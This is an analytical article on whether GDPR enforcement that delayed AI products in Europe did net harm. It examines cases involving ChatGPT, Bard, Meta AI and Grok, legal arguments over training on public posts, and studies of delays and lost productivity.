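# Does GDPR enforcement that delays AI products in Europe do more harm than good?

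## How data protection authorities have held up AI products

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, in force since 2018. An independent public body in each member state, the data protection authority, enforces it. Since early 2023, these authorities have several times led AI companies to postpone products in Europe, stop training models on Europeans' data, or switch off services already in use. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about a month late in 2023. In June 2024, Meta put off training its AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and the delay lasted most of a year. Companies, competitiveness advocates and the US government argue that such interventions do Europeans more harm than good. The authorities and consumer groups reply that the interventions enforce a fundamental right. So does noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, founded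 by Max Schrems, that brings complaints and lawsuits under the GDPR.

### The rules and the means of enforcing them

Personal data is any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, from collecting it to erasing it, according to the glossary in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). A public post under its writer's own name is therefore personal data, and training a model on it is processing.

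A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to process personal data. AI companies have mostly preferred legitimate interest, which allows them to use data without consent if the use is necessary for a lawful aim and people's rights do not outweigh that aim. People then have a right to object, and if they do, the company must normally stop using their data. Using special category data, which covers matters such as health, religion, politics or sexuality, is illegal unless an exception applies. Before any high-risk use of personal data, the company must also write an impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

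With narrow exceptions, companies do not need a regulator's approval under the GDPR before launching a product. But they can later be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover for violations, so a letter from a regulator can be enough to stop a launch. In cross-border cases, the letter comes from the lead authority, which is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Google, Meta, X and (since 2024) OpenAI, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). A company with no EU establishment faces each national authority separately.

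An authority can ask a company informal questions before a launch, or request a pause, which the company can refuse. In urgent cases, the DPC can also ask the Irish High Court for an order suspending the processing. An authority can also issue its own emergency order, as Italy's has done.

### What "net harm" compares

An intervention did net harm if it left Europeans worse off than they would have been without it, not if it left them worse off than Americans. Only the delay that the authority added counts. If a company never meant to launch in Europe before June, a regulator that stepped in that June did not cause the wait up to then. Likewise, a new privacy control counts as a benefit only if the company would otherwise have built it later or not at all. Effects on people who never use the product count too, because their posts and messages may end up in its training data.

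How much Europeans lose also depends on what the company stops. If it keeps a chatbot out of Europe, they lose everything the chatbot would have done for them in the meantime. If it only stops training on European posts, they can still use the chatbot and lose at most the improvement those posts would have brought.

### Italy: Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted first and most forcefully. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. It was mainly concerned about children, because Luka had no real age check, and about emotionally fragile users. Luka later added an age check, but the Garante still judged it deficient when it fined the company €5 million in 2025.

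The next case, at the end of March 2023, was ChatGPT, which Italians had already been using for four months. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal ground for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italy. According to DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*, the service returned within a month with new warnings and an option for users to keep their chats out of training. This is the only episode with a ready-made comparison group, because the rest of the EU had access throughout, and economists have used it to study effects on work.

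In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in 2026. The training opt-out does not depend on whether the fine stands, because OpenAI had introduced it about twenty months before the fine to get back into Italy.

The Garante asked DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, what data it collected, on what legal ground, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. That left no room to negotiate changes like those that had allowed OpenAI to return. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

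### Bard: a month, or nearly four

Google opened Bard to people in the United States and the UK on 21 March 2023 (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). In May it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to launch in the EU in June. In the week of the planned launch, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said that his office had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment, Silicon Republic reported. The DPC sent Google a detailed set of questions, and Google paused the launch. The DPC did not find that Bard broke the law, and it did not order Google to do anything.

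Bard went live across Europe on 13 July, according to *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023). That was about four weeks after the date Google had planned and 114 days after the American release, so about twelve of the sixteen weeks between the two launches had passed before the planned date. *Silicon Republic* supposed that Google had held back because of the EU's stricter privacy law. That may well be right, and if so, the prospect of enforcement delayed Bard in Europe for longer than enforcement itself did. Google said only that it wanted to launch "responsibly", after talking to regulators and others.

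Doyle told The Irish Times (2023) that Google had made a number of changes during the four-week delay, chiefly more transparency and better controls for users. Google gave clear notices about how it used and stored data, and people could refuse to let it review their conversations. Users could also choose whether Google saved or deleted those conversations, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Fortune (2023), citing Reuters, reported an opt-out from data collection and noted that OpenAI already offered people in the EU something similar. According to CPO Magazine, Google also reportedly handed over the missing impact assessment but did not make it public. It agreed to review the service and report to the DPC after three months.

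The delay was short, and the gains from it were modest. The UK, which kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, gives some idea of whether the delay was necessary. On 15 June 2023, the same week that Google called off its EU launch, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office sent Google its own list of questions. The ICO (2023) asked, among other things, how Google corrected or erased inaccurate personal data in its training material, how many complaints it had received, and how likely children were to use Bard. It asked for answers by 6 July, when Bard had been available in the UK for more than three months. So a regulator applying nearly the same law could question Google without delaying the product, although it gave up the chance to do so before launch, when a company is most willing to make changes.

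### Meta: eleven months without European posts

In March 2024 Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) on public content that adults in Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised a number of problems with Meta, and in June Meta said it would pause the training, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meanwhile, noyb had filed complaints against Meta's reliance on legitimate interest. The DPC did not order the pause, and it applied to training, not to Meta's AI tool, although Euronews (2025) later wrote that the DPC had "ordered" Meta to halt the tool. Kelly and O'Shea noted in a legal briefing that the DPC never had to invoke its court powers.

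Meta set a new start date of 27 May 2025, so the pause lasted about eleven months. Only part of that time was spent fixing Meta's plans. On 4 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's authorities agree on common interpretations of the GDPR, for an opinion on AI models. The opinion came in December, so more than half of the pause had passed before the authorities agreed on the criteria they would apply, and it is hard to hold Meta responsible for that part. The DPC's defence is that the opinion gave companies one answer for the whole of Europe.

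Meta's pause produced more safeguards than Bard's delay. Meta rewrote its notices and gave people more warning. It made its objection form easier to use, made it work inside the apps and in every European country, and kept it open for over a year. Meta also improved how it de-identified data and filtered both the training set and the model's output, and it updated its impact assessment. The DPC required a further report, due in October 2025, on how well these measures worked. The pause can't be credited with every safeguard, because the DPC's list includes notifications sent to users in 2024, which Meta had begun sending before the pause. The basic design also stayed the same. Meta still trained on adults' public posts on the ground of legitimate interest, and it still included people who did not object.

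Meta released its chat assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. When it paused training on European posts in June 2024, it said that without European data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, and that it would therefore not launch there for the time being. In March 2025 it began bringing Meta AI to Europe, two months before the training on European posts was due to start. Europeans thus got the assistant about eighteen months after Americans. The pause can account for at most nine of those months, and even then Meta chose to make the launch depend on the training, which turned out not to be necessary.

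### Grok: training stopped, the chatbot stayed

On 7 May 2024, X began processing its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Kelly and O'Shea report that X had switched this data sharing on by default and added an opt-out setting only later. In a statement carried by eNCA's *X halts using personal data of Europeans to train AI*, X said the setting gave all its users a simple control that the rest of the industry did not offer.

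After long discussions with X, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the High Court in August 2024. No lead authority had done this before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). Ms Justice Reynolds accepted that the matter was urgent. She remarked that X seemed to agree that the extra safeguards were necessary, yet had introduced them only months after the processing began, and not for all users at once. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of European posts from between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made that undertaking permanent, and the case ended.

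Europeans kept access to Grok throughout. In a statement reported in Irish Legal News' *X to suspend use of EU users’ data for training AI chatbot*, X welcomed the fact that people in the EU could continue to use it. The intervention deprived the model of twelve weeks of European posts, which probably would not have added much to it. The benefit of the intervention is also uncertain. In comments reported in Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*, noyb objected that nobody had determined whether the training was legal, and asked what had happened to data already in the system. An out-of-court settlement could not resolve whether the training was legal.

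The DPC returned to Grok in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train the models (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It opened another in February 2026, after media reports that people were prompting Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Among other things, that inquiry is examining whether X carried out the required impact assessment. Neither inquiry delayed anything when it opened. In the image case, unlike with Bard, the regulator began work only after the media had reported the alleged harm. It is uncertain whether questions before launch would have prevented it.

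In November 2026, the DPC asked X to stop training models on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered while working. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice. EconoTimes reported the request and the suspension in *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, relying on reporting by POLITICO, and Gerke reported the same halt in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. The request again concerned training, and X did not have to withdraw the agent.

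### The cases that never made the news

The DPC does most of its work on AI by dealing with companies directly rather than through court cases. In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that it had dealt with companies over roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek, and the products ranged from language models to facial recognition and age checks. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that by May 2026 AI made up a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies, and generative AI made up 79% of that quarter.

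The process is voluntary. A company shows the DPC its plans and risk assessments before it starts processing data, and the DPC usually responds with recommendations. Above all, the DPC asks for transparency, which was involved in 72% of its supervision decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). In some of those cases, the company believed it had good reason not to tell people about the processing, for instance because fraudsters who knew about a detection system could evade it. The DPC holds that a company must inform people before it processes their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. It objects to notices that are hard to find or that sit in features nobody uses. It also reports improvements in companies' legal grounds for processing data, in how much data they collect and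 in the protection of children.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026) reports commissioner Dale Sunderland's remarks that companies have mostly accepted the recommendations, though he named X as a case where the regulator had to go to court. The DPC often presents this record as proof that privacy and innovation go together. In its entry for an international award, which is not neutral evidence, the Data Protection Commission (2025) complained that people often wrongly blame data protection for stifling innovation. Having only a few public stoppages among 180 products does not show that delays are rare, because the DPC's announcement does not count launches that slipped while a company was answering questions, or products that a company never brought to Europe.

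### AI agents

The newest interventions concern AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user and may need access to that person's email or messages. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several unnamed companies had planned to train their models on data that such tools extracted from private messages. The companies have now committed not to do so. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes training on private communications as a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

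Much of the DPC's concern is for people who never chose to use the agent. Someone who writes to a friend has no way of knowing that the friend has given an AI system access to the inbox, and so cannot object. An opt-out like those Meta and X offered their own users does not help them. The DPC has also told the companies not to train on special category data, such as health records that an agent finds in a connected app, unless they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data for training. Talks continue, and the DPC has said it will take further action if necessary.

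The demands apply only to training. A company can still offer Europeans an agent that reads their email, as long as it doesn't use what the agent reads to train its next model.

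## Whether the law required the pauses

Meta paused its AI training in June 2024 although no authority had ruled that the training was illegal. Whether it should have had to pause depends largely on whether the law lets a company train AI on people's posts without asking them. If the law clearly allows this, the DPC held up something lawful. If the law forbids it, the pause kept Meta from breaking the law on a very large scale, since about 260 million people in the EU used Facebook every month at the time, according to heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being*.

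The Bard and Grok cases concerned narrower duties. Google did not normally have to show the DPC its impact assessment before launching Bard, so the law did not strictly require it to wait. The case against X over Grok was simpler than the one against Meta because X, unlike Meta, gave people no way to object beforehand.

### The legitimate interest test, applied to one old post

Suppose a woman wrote in a public Facebook post in 2012 that her friend Jonas had epilepsy. Meta asks neither of them for consent before training on the post, so it relies on legitimate interest, which requires it to pass a three-step test.

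Under the first step, the aim must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives developing a conversational assistant as an example of an aim that can qualify. Meta passes this step easily, whatever the post contains.

The next test, necessity, requires that training on the data serve the aim and that no less intrusive method achieve it just as well. A model doesn't need Jonas's name to learn from the woman's sentence how people write about illness. The EDPB suggests replacing real names in training data with invented ones, and considers this especially suitable for language models. So one could argue that Meta may use the post only with the name masked.

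The third step is to weigh Meta's interest against the rights of the people concerned. The relevant factors include how sensitive the data is, how its use could affect them, and whether they could reasonably expect that use. People posting in 2012 did not expect their posts to be used to train a chatbot. Jonas may never have seen the post, and he may not have a Facebook account. In Meta's favor, the post is one sentence among billions, and Meta isn't trying to find out anything about him. A reasonable regulator could decide for or against Meta.

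Even if Meta passes all three steps, Jonas's epilepsy is special category data, which Meta may process only under an exception. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but Jonas's friend published this, not Jonas. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data sets in which a company cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data when collecting them. If even one sensitive item falls under no exception, the company may not process any of the set. Taken literally, the ruling could make it illegal to train on the whole collection because of the friend's post, and the same would be true of almost any large scrape of the web.

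### What the EDPB decided, and what it left open

The DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion because the national authorities had no common position. One disagreement was whether a finished model contains personal data. If it does not, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that language models are not personal data, according to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critical account of the German cases.

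The EDPB rejected any general rule of that kind. It wrote that a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can retain personal data even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting anyone's data from it directly and of getting that data by prompting it are both insignificant, using any method that the company or an outsider is reasonably likely to use. The company has to show this with documents and tests, and resisting known attacks doesn't prove that the model will resist new ones. Authorities may also demand more of a model that anyone can use than of one that only a company's employees can reach, which matters for Meta because it has let people download its Llama models.

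The EDPB confirmed that legitimate interest can be a valid ground for training, but set demanding conditions. Mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that people expect it. Safeguards help a company in the balancing step only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. One example is an unconditional opt-out before training starts, since the ordinary right to object depends on a person's particular situation. Meta's 2024 objection form came close to that in practice. It asked for a reason, but in a test described in Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe* (2024), Meta generally accepted objections without one within seconds.

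If a company trains a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to delete part or all of the data set, or even the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. Another business that wants to use the model must make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. But if the developer afterwards makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation should not affect its later use. A company that trains a model before resolving whether the training is lawful may therefore be fined but still keep the product.

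The EDPB left most of the decisions to individual authorities, including whether a given model is anonymous, whether a company's interest prevails, and which penalty fits. It also expressly did not analyse special category data, beyond recalling the court's strict rulings. The opinion gave the DPC criteria but did not settle whether Meta could train on information about Jonas's epilepsy.

### noyb's argument and Meta's replies

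noyb complained to eleven national authorities in June 2024 and sent Meta a formal demand to stop in May 2025. Its first premise is that Meta has no interest strong enough to override people's rights. On noyb's website, Schrems points out that the Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, and asks how AI training could fare any better. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) drew the same comparison in a letter to Meta. Meta told Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) that it complied fully with EU law. It also argued, as ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* reports, that its model needed Europeans' posts to reflect their languages, geography and culture.

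The advertising ruling helps noyb less than Schrems suggests. Meta builds a profile of each user to target advertising, but it does not need to do that to train AI. The court also accepted that improving a product can in principle be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users did not expect it.

noyb's second premise is that Meta should have asked for consent instead of offering an opt-out. It says that Meta could learn Europe's languages if only 10% of users agreed, and that OpenAI and Mistral make better models without any social media data. Meta replied in 2024 that the law did not require consent. It had sent more than two billion notifications, heise online reported, and it left out minors' profiles and private messages. It added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European data. The exclusion of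 private messages later turned out to have a gap: in September 2025 Pesch found a notice in which Meta made an exception for messages that someone in the chat had shared with its AI.

noyb offers no evidence for the 10%, and the GDPR does not rank consent above legitimate interest. Still, the success of rivals without access to Facebook makes it harder to believe that Meta needed everyone's posts. Asking for consent would not have solved the whole problem either. Jonas's friend could have agreed to the use of her post, but she could not have agreed on his behalf.

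noyb's third premise, about old posts and people who do not use Meta's services, covers people like Jonas. Meta said users could object to the use of their old posts or make them private. That works for someone with an account who remembers what she wrote. But people had to log in to reach the objection form, and an objection did not cover what others had posted about them, according to a Wolters Kluwer article. A separate form for data from outside sources required a screenshot and the prompt that had made the AI reveal the person's information.

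The fourth premise is that Meta cannot properly separate different people's data or different kinds of data, and so cannot exclude what the law forbids it to use. Meta replied that it de-identified the data. That is a good answer for this post, because the sentence about epilepsy hardly identifies anyone if Meta removes Jonas's full name. It is a weaker answer for photographs, because Meta does not blur faces, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

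### Whether training can be undone

noyb's last premise is that Meta has no practical way to take data out of a model after training. If so, a later fine comes too late for the people concerned, and an authority that wants to protect them has to act before the training starts. How far this is true depends on what one wants to undo.

One person's data largely can't be removed from a model after training. Training adjusts a vast number of parameters together, so a company can't simply find and delete the ones that hold information about Jonas's epilepsy. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) warned users of this in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) and advised them to object before the start date. A company can filter certain information out of a chatbot's answers. There are also techniques for erasing data from a trained model, but the EDPB describes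 them only as attempts to remove or suppress it.

A company can, however, reverse the training by deleting the whole model and training a new one without the disputed posts. noyb itself relies on this when it argues that, if it won an injunction, Meta would have to delete any illegally trained system, including one that mixed European and other data. In practice an authority would hesitate to order deletion, because it has to consider whether that is feasible and proportionate. It is hard to imagine that posts like the one about Jonas would lead an authority to destroy a model that hundreds of millions of people use. A company loses much less if the authority stops it before training.

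Once a company has released a model for download, deleting its own copy does not remove the copies other people hold. An objection to the company does not affect those copies either, as Hense and Wagner (2025) point out in *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, an opinion for Germany's federation of consumer organisations. The case for acting before training is therefore much stronger for a model like Llama than for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

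But this permanence would harm Jonas only if the model revealed his illness or, as Pesch stresses, generated something false about him. She notes that researchers have extracted nearly verbatim text and personal contact details from several models, including versions of Llama. Most of the results do not carry over to other models, so they don't show how likely a model is to repeat a single old post. The post is already public, but almost nobody will scroll back to 2012 to find it, and a chatbot could make it much easier to come across.

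The argument from irreversibility is most convincing for the right to object. Meta applied objections only to future training, so people had to object in time or lose the chance. In 2024 they had about five weeks between the first notices and the planned start, and Pesch recalls that Meta hid the form so well that news outlets published instructions for finding it. It was reasonable to make Meta fix this first, but that justifies only a pause long enough to improve the form and notify people again, which need not take eleven months.

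### The German courts

The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia took the question to court. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April 2025 and applied for an emergency injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start.

The court found that Meta's aim of building an AI assistant was clear and legitimate. On necessity, it believed Meta's evidence that synthetic data would not work as well (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It also accepted that a model trained only on anonymised data, or only on data from people's use of the product, would be worse.

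Balancing the interests was harder. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court found that people who posted after 26 June 2024 could expect the training because Meta had announced it, but it could not establish any such expectation for older posts. It still decided for Meta because users could object or make their posts private, and because a ban would undermine the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of leading the world in trustworthy AI. People mentioned in other users' posts had neither option, but the court thought the training affected them only slightly and was unlikely to cause them any particular disadvantage.

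On special category data, the court held that people who post publicly about their own health have made the information public. For posts about other people's health, it drew on the Court of Justice's rulings on search engines and took the view that the ban on processing such data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. According to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), it reasoned that Meta was not targeting individuals, and that lawmakers had acknowledged in the AI Act that generative AI needs huge amounts of data. The judges were not certain of this view, and heise online reports that they intended to refer the point to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

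Under this ruling Meta may use the post about Jonas until he asks it not to. Hense and Wagner object to the comparison with search engines because Jonas can search for his own name and ask Google to remove a result, but he cannot search a training set, and after training there is no result to remove. Their law firm represented the consumer organisation in Cologne, so they are not neutral, but the objection is a good one. They also cite the Court of Justice's *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, under which an online marketplace must look for sensitive data in advertisements before publishing them. They concede that courts have not yet decided whether that ruling applies to AI training.

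Pesch also criticises the court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a short DPC statement that was issued the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. She doubts that the judges understood that Meta was training a general-purpose model. Two people who attended the hearing, one from the applicant's side, told her that the judges had indicated that Meta's plans would violate the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, before ruling the opposite the next day. The ruling came from emergency proceedings, which allow only a brief examination, so it supports Meta's position less strongly than a full judgment would.

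Hamburg's authority changed course twice. According to Pesch's two witnesses, it gave up its view that language models are not personal data at the Cologne hearing and said that it would act against Meta. Taylor Wessing (2025), citing press reports, wrote that the authority planned to prohibit training on people in Germany for at least three months. On 27 May the authority dropped the plan, citing the ruling and the need for a consistent European position. Meta began the training that day.

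A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June. The court dismissed the application on 12 August as not urgent, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April. But the judges indicated that there might well be a violation, particularly over special category data. Hense and Wagner report that the judges also said people without an account had no realistic chance of learning about the training and objecting to it. The two courts therefore leaned in opposite directions on a post like the one about Jonas, and neither gave a final answer.

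Hense and Wagner report that nobody had started main proceedings by December 2025, and no ruling from a higher court appears to have followed. A reference to the Court of Justice takes more than 17 months on average. Meanwhile, Meta has trained on the posts, and the longer that continues, the less a final ruling can do for the people who wrote the posts or appear in them.

### The same question in the UK

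The UK's ICO also asked Meta to pause the same plans in June 2024. Meta simplified its objection form, gave people longer to use it, and announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead in the UK, eight months before the EU pause ended. The ICO did not block the training, but it stressed that it had not approved it and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

The DPC reached a similar outcome in May 2025, when it let the training go ahead without formally ruling that it was lawful. So the British case suggests that the law required a better form and proper notice, but did not require a regulator to wait for an opinion from the EDPB. The DPC had a reason to wait that the ICO lacked, because it acts for the whole EU and other authorities can act on their own, as Hamburg's nearly did even after the opinion.

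The ICO has still scrutinised AI companies since then. In December 2024, after a long consultation, it concluded that legitimate interest was the only realistic legal ground for training generative AI on data scraped from the web. It said developers would have to show why they could not use less intrusive sources, such as licensed data, and tell people much more about what they were doing. In June 2025 it announced plans for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In February 2026, like the DPC, it opened formal investigations over Grok's sexualised images.

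## What the delays cost

When Meta paused its AI training in June 2024, it said the delay would harm Europeans. Fratta (2024), one of Meta's privacy policy directors, argued in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that Europeans would get new AI products later than other people, and that Europe would lose innovation and competition in AI. Fratta also argued that the products would be worse, because a model that had not learned from Europeans' posts would not properly understand their languages, their culture or what they were discussing online.

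Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can count the days between two launches. Meta would have to test the claim about language by training the same model with and without European posts and comparing the answers, and Fratta offered no such comparison. The claim about innovation is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the products that would have existed without the pause.

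### Meta AI without European posts

Meta's later conduct weakens the claim about language. Its assistant launched in Europe in March 2025, in 41 countries and six European languages, according to Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The Decoder reported that Meta confirmed it had not trained the model on EU users' data.

Anthropic has no social network to train on, but Euronews reported that it had already opened its chatbot Claude to Europeans in May 2024, with support for French, Spanish, German and Italian. European posts may well have improved Meta's model, since a chatbot that writes correct Italian may still miss slang and local jokes, but going without that improvement is a much smaller loss for users than having no assistant in their own language.

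The claim about late access is true, but comparing the EU with the United States alone exaggerates the delay. Meta AI reached India in June 2024 and the UK in October 2024, according to Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025). Indians thus waited nine months longer than Americans, though the GDPR played no part. The EU got the assistant five months after the UK, whose regulator had also asked Meta to pause its training.

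Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that some products would come late, perhaps "one, two months, half a year later" than elsewhere, according to an article by Oona Lagercrantz for the think tank CEPA. Bard's delay of nearly four months fits that estimate. Meta AI's delay of eighteen months is three times her upper figure, although the pause can't account for all of it.

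### How often Europe waits

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives a broader count. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

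GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. It considers data protection law the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to face more trouble than text-only models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

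The 68 cases appear to be the EU and UK cases added together, since 11% of 375 releases is about 41 for the EU and 7% is about 26 for the UK. A model that was late in both places would then count twice. Even if all twelve cases that GovAI does not attribute to regulation were in the EU, regulation would still be the main cause of about 29 EU cases, or 8% of all releases. Markeviciute goes too far in blaming data protection rules for the whole 11% in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

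A delay does more harm when the model is the best one available. GovAI checked whether the delayed models were the best at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by their results on many tests. The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model, but the EU waited 71 days for the web version of one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, in spring 2024. European developers could still build it into their own software from the same day as Americans. Only people who wanted to use it as a chatbot had to wait, and they could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

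Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies now have better compliance departments and stronger commercial reasons to launch everywhere, and that regulators have clarified how the law applies to language models. If the clarification mattered, the months the DPC spent waiting for the EDPB's opinion in 2024 may have helped later products arrive on time.

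Europeans missed out on some models in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. Companies released a few, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. US export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, a model that had been widely available. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its researchers cautioned that enforcement of the Act could cause delays later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). The EU could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the period GovAI studied.

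### Whether regulation was the real reason

GovAI had to infer the causes of delays from public sources, which sometimes offer little evidence. When Claude reached Europe, heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* cited only "media reports" for the view that data protection rules had kept it out. Anthropic also opened Claude to Canadians only after it had released Opus, and Canada is not under the GDPR. Canada has its own privacy law, so the comparison does not rule out regulation as a cause. But a young company expanding one region at a time would have produced much the same pattern.

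Companies also have a motive to blame regulators. Lagercrantz writes that many European policymakers suspect American companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies insist they are being prudent. Meta gave the suspicion some support when it made its assistant's launch depend on training, then launched without that training. Still, a company that stays out of a market of 450 million people loses users to its rivals, which gives it a reason not to delay just to make a political point.

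The EU and the UK can be compared without relying on anyone's stated reasons for the delays. Their data protection laws are nearly identical, yet about fifteen more releases came late or not at all in the EU. GovAI thinks this is likely because EU regulators enforce the rules more aggressively and are slower to clarify them. That is plausible, but language support may also explain part of the gap, since a UK launch needs only English and GovAI lists language support among the other causes of delay.

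Regulation can also delay a product without any enforcement, since a company may hold back a model before it hears from any authority, as Google probably did with Bard. Some well-known delays have little to do with the GDPR. Apple, for example, blamed the Digital Markets Act when it kept Apple Intelligence features out of the EU.

Even a perfect count of delays would not measure the harm they do, because a minor update and a model that millions of people are waiting for each count as one release.

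### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Economists have come closest to measuring harm from a delay by studying the four weeks in April 2023 when Italians could not use ChatGPT. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in activity in Italy with the change over the same days in similar countries, and treated the difference as the effect of losing ChatGPT. Three of their papers use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every contribution.

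Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within three weeks of the suspension that Italian developers' output had fallen by around 50% for two working days. Their evidence was narrower. Among the more than 8,000 users they followed in Italy, Austria and France, the fall was in releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. On a given day, about 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation made a release. In Italy that share fell by 1.2 percentage points, and the effect disappeared later in the week. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

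A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before the suspension and four after it. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, though they resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

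Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the most likely reason is that ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in early 2023 and beginners could not spot the errors. But they could not rule out that ChatGPT had distracted people instead.

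In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the suspension, four during it and four after. They also matched Italian developers with similar ones abroad. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to add code to a project. During the suspension, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4%. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, while more experienced users showed no significant loss. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although the statistical evidence for that is weak.

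Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's four-day study was too short to capture the full effect, but this cannot explain the whole disagreement. In Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates, the largest fall, about 8%, came in the first week, which includes those four days. The second and third weeks show no significant fall. The teams also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much they did. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they used amounts instead.

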